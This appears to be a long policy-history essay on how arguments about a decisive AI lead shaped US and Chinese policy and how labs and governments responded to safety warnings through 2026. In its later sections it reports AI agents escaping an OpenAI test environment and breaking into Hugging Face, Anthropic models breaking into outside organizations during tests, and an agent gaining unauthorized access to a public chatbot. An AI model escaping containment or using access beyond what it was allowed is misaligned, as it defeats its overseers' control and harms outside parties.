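Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar proposal that October without asking for a government laboratory. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI might do, especially in medicine, but its section on peace and democracy recommends an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent.

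Amodei and Aschenbrenner both model their offer of shared benefits on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. In both plans, adversaries accept the offer because they can no longer win. Amodei hopes that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, a version of the dominance prize in which a coalition wins. A coalition is less frightening than a dictator because its members can restrain one another, but the governments it excluded would have nearly as much reason to fear it, and so to race.

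His plan leaves the AI companies in private hands, including his own, which would presumably supply the coalition. One part of the plan was already American policy, since the Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, two years before he wrote.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reports. Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating.

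The Commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half of this definition matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second half is close to superintelligence. It is therefore unclear what the programme would have to build to count as a success.

The recommendation also leaves out safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could slow down without falling behind, but the Commission recommended racing and didn't propose a pause. The original Manhattan Project was secret even from the Vice President, while the Commission publicly called for a race in the first line of its first recommendation.

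The Commission gave general reasons for racing. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, argues that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour, particularly where there is an advantage in moving first. This claim about influence and wealth is much weaker than the claim that the winner could rule everyone else.

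According to *The New Cold War* (Snider, 2024), the Commission cited performance charts from 2024, on which Chinese models were closing the gap, as evidence that China was catching up. Such charts are good evidence that Chinese companies could build strong language models, but poor evidence that the Chinese state had a programme to build AGI. Critics complained on the day of publication that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on very little evidence. China's government did aim to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it could pursue that goal without trying to build AGI.

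The Commission had taken testimony on AI at a hearing on 1 February 2024. The transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), includes an opening statement by Commissioner Jacob Helberg. A witness from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, spoke about China's AI industry in general, covering investment, the institutions behind its commercial development, and how Beijing regulates it. The hearing was four months before *Situational Awareness* came out, so the witnesses cannot have drawn on it. The commissioners had more than five months after its release to read it before they published their report.

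Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Strategists have said the same about steamships and aircraft. The following February, two of his colleagues, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025), which found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

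### The Genesis Mission

A year after the Commission's report, President Trump signed an order that read like a response to it. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025) describes the country as being in a race for global technology dominance in AI. It also compares the new mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

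The order sets up a shared platform for science. According to Converge Digest, the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single secure system, where researchers can train AI models and run AI agents in priority fields. The University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025) mentions "closed-loop" experimentation, in which AI proposes an experiment, laboratory equipment carries it out, and the results guide the next proposal. The Department of Energy (2025) aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

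The Genesis Mission uses AI as a tool for other sciences, whereas an AGI project would try to build a machine that could do most cognitive work, and to finish before China. The mission could succeed with specialized models that aren't AGI, and the order doesn't merge the leading AI companies or move their researchers to a secure site. Its ten-year timetable for doubling the output of science is also strange for anyone who believes in an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expected a decade of algorithmic progress within a single year and superintelligence by 2030, when the plan would be only half finished.

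The platform could still be useful to a national AGI project. The Department of Energy owns the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it has long experience with secret research and some of the world's largest computers. But the government would have to decide to use them for that purpose, and it did not do so in the order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that, under guidance to the Marine Corps, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern any AI system, so the term's spread is not evidence that officials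 have accepted Bostrom's argument.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ensure America "continues to lead the World". He had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military, but it is a task force. It will not be an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the task force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its report is due at the start of February 2027.

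Clayton came close to Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He added that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to deal with. But he didn't say what the country should be first to build, how far ahead it needed to be, or whether it should use any of its lead to slow down.

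In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate investigations and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The same month, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said the office's mission was to ensure "decisive military superiority across every domain". This phrase resembles "decisive strategic advantage" more closely than anything in the Genesis order. However, armed forces always want to be superior, and The Vanguard USA reports that the office's existing programmes will continue uninterrupted.

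None of these measures is a national project to build AGI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the predictions in *Situational Awareness* as of May 2026, judges that they have held up much better on technology than on politics. By then the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Aschenbrenner's deadline for the project runs to 2028, so he may still be proved right.

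### Did officials take the idea from insiders?

The clearest citations of *Situational Awareness* come from other advocates. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) links to it alongside the Commission's report. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and they cover many of Aschenbrenner's subjects, including espionage, staff vetting and the chain of command. They also link to a September 2024 post in which Ivanka Trump recommended the essays. The argument had therefore reached Donald Trump's family before the election, but she held no office, and her post isn't evidence that her father read them. An article in Small Wars Journal, which has military readers, calls the essays' timelines remarkably accurate so far. Such praise may shape what officers think in a few years, but it can't explain a decision the government has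 already made.

Appointments provide even less support. Clayton is a corporate lawyer with no background in technology, and his predecessor as the White House's lead AI adviser, David Sacks, is a venture capitalist. None of the Super Intelligence Force's four named leaders came from an AI laboratory or AI risk research. Helberg did become an under secretary of state, but he came into government through Palantir and the Commission.

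Export controls on chips are a better test, because they follow directly from the argument and both Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted them. A government that believed a few months' lead could be decisive would be very unlikely to make it easier for its rival to buy chips. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that the United States had loosened its controls by May 2026. Selling chips to China makes more sense for a government that sees AI as an important industry and wants American companies to dominate it.

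The Commission's recommendation is the most likely case of influence because it called for AGI, as though a single invention would settle the contest with China. A body worried only about Chinese competition could have proposed more money for AI research, chips and power stations. The idea of a decisive invention came from AI labs and writers on AI risk, and it was rare in Washington before ChatGPT. The commissioners could have picked it up from Aschenbrenner, but also from Altman's interviews or newspaper coverage of OpenAI, whose stated purpose was to build AGI. For his Genesis Mission, Trump kept the Commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project but dropped the goal of AGI.

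## Who spread the story of a race with China, and whether Beijing is racing

The U.S.-China Commission called for a race to AGI on the assumption that China was already racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes that assumption. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), an essay quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He argues that, by that standard, the story of the United States and China racing for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. If he is right, Americans did not learn of the race by watching China, and some may have learned to expect it from warnings about a decisive strategic advantage.

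*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces the story from 2017 to 2025. It follows technology companies that used the prospect of a Chinese victory to ask for export controls, military contracts or lighter regulation. One of the four also sets out their argument in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A study with this focus will tend to emphasize companies, and other scholars put more weight on governments. A review by He and Heeks of academic and policy writing about an "AI cold war" found that officials and policy commentators largely drove the idea, because they saw AI as crucial to national security.

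### Companies and defence officials tell the story first

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from July 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, said it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some Americans took the announcement as the start of a new technological contest, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared it to the space race.

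Executives soon found uses for the idea. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data. He warned that if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI both won large military contracts.

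None of these arguments depends on superintelligence. Zuckerberg was defending a product against regulators, and Karp and Wang were selling to an army that wanted better tools than its rivals had.

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to the *New Yorker* investigation that also described OpenAI's "countries plan". Altman had helped found OpenAI partly to stop Google from being first to AGI, and now he was presenting China as the competitor to fear. His pitch directly links a lab founded on the dominance warning to the story of a race with China. But one official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", and OpenAI got its billions from Microsoft instead.

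Some people who worried about AI risk tried to stop this kind of talk. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that either the race story or an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition among companies for a small pool of researchers and China's announcement of its ambitions. They did not call the story a fiction at that point. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage countries to cooperate. Their warning had little visible effect on the people using race talk to win contracts.

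### Risk researchers and the chip controls

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commissioners called American technological predominance "the backbone of its economic and military power", a line quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and wanted tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

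In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. WIRED traced the key work on the restrictions to several people who had overlapped at the research centre CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and had also worked at Schmidt's commission. Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million, also funded CSET, the RAND Corporation and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer describes this network and discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. This makes its account more credible, because the funding gives it a reason to play the network down.

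In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022 a concern that anyone might misuse advanced AI turned into a concern that China in particular might gain a strategic tool if it reached AGI first. After ChatGPT appeared, according to Transformer, people in Washington's policy circles increasingly believed that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

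This is the best evidence that the dominance warning influenced American policy. One of the people who helped prepare the controls had worked at Bostrom's institute and almost certainly knew Bostrom's argument. But Transformer cites no memo or testimony in which an official gives that argument as the reason for the controls. The Commerce Department said publicly that it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems, and an official who had never thought about AGI could have supported the policy for that reason alone. The controls also came a month before ChatGPT, and belief in imminent AGI spread through the administration afterwards. Fear of a Chinese AGI therefore better explains why the administration kept tightening the controls than why it introduced them.

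### The race under Trump

The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A code below linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and stood to gain from more military spending on AI. But money may not have been Wang's only concern. Two months later he and Schmidt published a paper with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the three warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

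The White House published its AI Action Plan that July under the title *Winning the Race*. As *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out, the plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The next sentence gives a more modest reason for racing, which is that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan's measures fit that aim. They include removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres, discouraging state laws on AI, buying more AI for the government and getting other countries to use American technology. Someone could support all of these measures without believing that the winner could permanently rule the losers.

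Some of the officials behind the policy rejected the idea that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the president's lead adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Nvidia, which makes many of the chips used to train AI, made a similar argument against export controls, and the administration later let it ship its H200 chips to China under conditions.

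Some officials therefore believed in a race without believing that its winner would gain dominance. Under Biden, officials who feared that China might build AGI first had a reason to keep chips from it. Trump officials who doubted that AGI was coming soon still said they were in a race, but they wanted to sell China more chips. Companies had easy access to these officials. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount. Trump's administration adopted much of what the companies were asking for, though the donations do not prove that they persuaded him of anything.

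### Using China against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the extra speed makes a country safer overall. He disputes all three. Against the first, he writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

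California's bill SB 1047 was an early test of the argument. It would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, and organizations worried about catastrophic AI risk supported it. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, had written in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. He was using a warning about dominance against people who feared losing control of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them, so the argument about China may not have decided the veto.

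Politicians and companies used the argument more widely after Trump returned to office. Vice President J.D. Vance said that if the United States paused AI for safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its recommendations for the Action Plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth was accepting some risk of losing control of AI in order to move faster, the trade-off Bostrom warned competitors would make.

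The argument did not always succeed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which a technology trade group called important in the race against China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that, by May 2026, a group backed by technology figures was paying influencers to describe China as a technological threat. Some industry allies also suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to data centres, which experts told Capelouto was far-fetched.

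People who want to slow AI down also treat China as a limit on how much they can. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies could slow their AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries allowed. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, she reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and the implicit answer seemed to be "the larger, the better". Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, but people kept finding other signs that China might be winning. She thinks they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements, or one impressive example for the whole industry. Unless the United States decides how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down, any increase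 can look like a reason to seek a larger one.

### What China has said it wants

The State Council's July 2017 plan gave China an economic goal, calling AI "a new engine of economic development", as Business Standard's *How China using cheap AI will get the world hooked* reports. The plan also placed AI at the centre of international competition.

Some accounts trace China's 2017 AI plan to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called this China's "Sputnik moment". If these accounts are right, DeepMind, which had found its first major investor through people warning about AI, also helped to draw China into the competition. But the match against Ke Jie came less than two months before the plan, very little time to write a national strategy. Chinese ministries had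 also issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, after Lee Sedol's defeat, so AlphaGo may still have added urgency to work already under way. Even then, Chinese officials learned from AlphaGo that the technology worked, which they could see without reading Bostrom, and the economic case for AI would have appealed to them anyway.

China's later policies are also mostly about using AI. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion in value to other industries. The August 2025 AI Plus initiative, the government's broadest AI strategy, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the March 2026 Five-Year Plan, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which leaves it free to take several routes or none. The Chinese term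 for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so it does not necessarily refer to a machine that surpasses people at everything.

Chinese companies have been less cautious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Transformer argues that Chinese companies spend a fraction of what American labs do, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI. But Zhipu is small, and Alibaba and ByteDance are investing much more. RAND puts private Chinese investment in the tens of billions of dollars, which is far below American spending but enough to support a serious attempt at AGI.

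In its official statements on AI safety, China stresses cooperation. In 2019 a national committee of experts published principles under which AI should enhance "the common well-being of humanity". China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. These statements are weak evidence of restraint, because China gave up little by making them and a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader. The dialogue on AI that China and the United States agreed to in 2026 will be a better test if it requires either of them to give something up.

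### Whether China is racing for dominance

The case that China is not racing rests mainly on what its government has not done. It has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. According to RAND, it is building a national network to pool capacity across public and private data centres, but pooling capacity for many users is different from reserving it for one huge training run. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which the government would probably stop if it expected one of those companies to win control of the world.

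Experts in China also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A government that listened to them would have reason to fund robots, which are also useful in factories.

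Those who think Beijing is racing can reply that this evidence could miss a secret project. The American government kept its first atomic bomb project secret, and China could do the same with an AGI project, though its chips and electricity would be hard to hide. Beijing has also begun to treat AI as a matter of security. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Companies that wanted only useful, cheap products might do this too, but it suggests that these three care about staying close to the leaders.

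China may also be holding back because it has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, a larger supply of chips could change China's strategy even if its leaders' ambitions stayed the same. A country in second place also has good reason to let the leader pay for expensive experiments and then copy whatever works. It could follow closely for years and try to overtake the leader only near the end.

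On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants economic and military strength from AI but has not committed to being first to superintelligence, though some Chinese companies do want to be first. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that China was "running several different AI races" at once, but he still recommended export controls. So someone can reject the story of a single race to AGI and still think the United States should compete with China.

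### Whether American actions changed China's plans

Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the idea of an arms race with China "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Arbel and Tokson think the idea could create a security dilemma between the two countries. The prophecy has come true only if American words or controls led Chinese officials to do something they would not have done otherwise.

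Beijing has responded most clearly on chips. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its products, which the company denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected the government to push harder for self-sufficiency as a result. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the American restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged innovation in China as to have held it back. But the State Council's 2017 plan had already blamed China's lag in AI on a lack of "high-end chips", as *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records, and the industry ministry had made chips for training neural networks a priority. The controls therefore strengthened an aim that China had held for at least five years.

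The controls may also have slowed China's progress towards AGI. RAND found that companies short of computing power had to choose between improving their models now and making themselves less vulnerable to sanctions later. Money and engineers used to replace Nvidia's chips cannot go into building larger models. So the controls may have made China more hostile to American technology and less able to race with the United States, at least for some years.

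There is little sign that American talk of dominance changed China's policy on AGI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to general AI in April 2023, six months after the chip controls, but ChatGPT had come out five months earlier and may have prompted the call instead. The Action Plan declared a race for global dominance in July 2025, and the AI Plus initiative followed a month later without mentioning AGI. A month is too short for a large bureaucracy to rewrite a strategy, but China had had time to respond by March 2026, and the Five-Year Plan still contained only its cautious phrase about exploring.

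The Action Plan may have had a subtler effect on the Chinese debate about safety. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This second-hand account of one person's remark does not show that the plan changed any decision in Beijing. But the security dilemma would begin this way, with people who favour restraint losing arguments at home.

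Each country has reacted more visibly to the other's products. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release helped DeepSeek by showing other developers that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI safety. Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. DeepSeek's engineers could have copied a successful method, and Sacks could have feared a foreign competitor, even if nobody had warned that the winner might rule the world.

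## What companies and governments did after public warnings

Between March 2023 and November 2026, AI researchers and executives issued a series of public warnings about advanced AI, nearly all of them mainly about losing control of it. In theory, these warnings should have slowed development, while warnings that the winner could rule everyone else should have sped it up. Public statements allow a test of only the first effect, because people who stressed dominance in these years, such as Aschenbrenner, were mostly arguing for an American lead. Dominance was at most a secondary concern in the letters and essays that called for restraint.

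### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, including Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They feared that machines might outnumber and replace people, and objected to letting "unelected tech leaders" decide whether to build such machines. They did not say that one of those leaders might rule the world.

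No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, though not as a concession to the letter. Dario Amodei declined to sign, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*. He later said that studying the dangers of such weak models would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

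Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have given him the idea. He announced the company in July. His motives were mixed, but he was asking his competitors to pause while he prepared to catch up with them.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a much shorter warning on 30 May, a single 22-word sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nautilus lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among the signatories. The warning did not mention a pause or a winner of the AI race, so the heads of the three laboratories could sign it without changing their plans.

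Governments did more than the companies. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded on Twitter that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later announced a summit on AI safety. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the government if they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not restrict training, and no model known at the time had used that much computing. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration on catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models.

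In his message, Sunak linked his concern to the May statement, although he had already discussed AI risk with the heads of the three laboratories the week before it came out. Biden's reasons are less clear. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found plenty more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

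The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous July. Three weeks later, at a follow-up summit in Paris, Vice President Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign that summit's declaration. The American reversal resulted from an election, and nothing suggests that the 2023 warnings provoked it.

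### The October 2025 call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The call listed loss of freedom and extinction among the dangers, so it touched on both warnings, but its central demand was the condition about control.

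Within about a month of the call, Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and Trump launched the Genesis Mission. Both steps went against the call, but neither looks like a response to it. Microsoft had just signed an agreement with OpenAI freeing Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, a comparison that had been circulating since the U.S.-China Commission's report a year earlier.

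Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the main attempt to turn the idea into law, a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place and create a new Cabinet-level agency. In a statement on 3 September 2026, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Sanders justified the bill by pointing out that the companies' own leaders admitted they did not fully understand the technology. The best-known resignation of the year came five days after that statement, so the bill was not a response to it.

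### Hugging Face, Coxon and Amodei

In July 2026 employees of leading AI laboratories published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". That same month OpenAI lost control of some of the roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in an internal cybersecurity test. These agents escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026).

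The first pauses followed in August. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies acted after the employees' letter, but the break-ins were sufficient reason to stop without it.

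Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the companies kept building it partly because each wanted to be first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that even if the companies learned to control superintelligence, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

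A television interviewer asked Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, whether the Trump administration shared the fear that AI could end humanity within a decade. According to Nautilus, she replied that "we are in a race with China" and that the government wanted to manage AI responsibly.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) told the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons, both of which predated the resignation. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of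 billions of dollars of damage, and that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

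Altman replied within an hour. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he agreed with Amodei by name, called outside evaluators a good idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Few responses in these years are so clearly connected to a particular warning. But Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so Amodei may have influenced the promise and its timing more than the underlying concern. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold the results.

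AI companies kept raising money during these exchanges. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports the two men's support for pacing alongside Anthropic's draft application to sell shares and a $20 billion fundraising round at xAI. Anthropic completed its share sale in November, ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, and could then pay for far more computing.

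### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September, during the Irish Open at Trump's golf course in County Clare, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter regulation. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that people were raising dangers that would never happen. Rendall and colleagues quote a version of his remarks in capital letters, with a promise that America would keep leading "China, and all others".

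The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, and he complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

When a reporter asked Trump about slowing down, he answered by talking about the value of winning. His reply is connected to Amodei's call at least through the reporter's question, and it succinctly states the dominance prize. This does not show that Amodei made him race. Trump had wanted to win a race with China since at least the Action Plan of July 2025, and he announced no new measure that day. He may also have used "winning" to mean only that American companies would sell AI to the rest of the world.

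### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's broadest pause came later that month, when it suspended the training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, connects the pause to a series of security incidents. In one of them, which OpenAI dated to 20 September, eight days after the essay, an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. That incident explains the timing of the pause better than Altman's public agreement with Amodei does, though the agreement may have made the decision easier.

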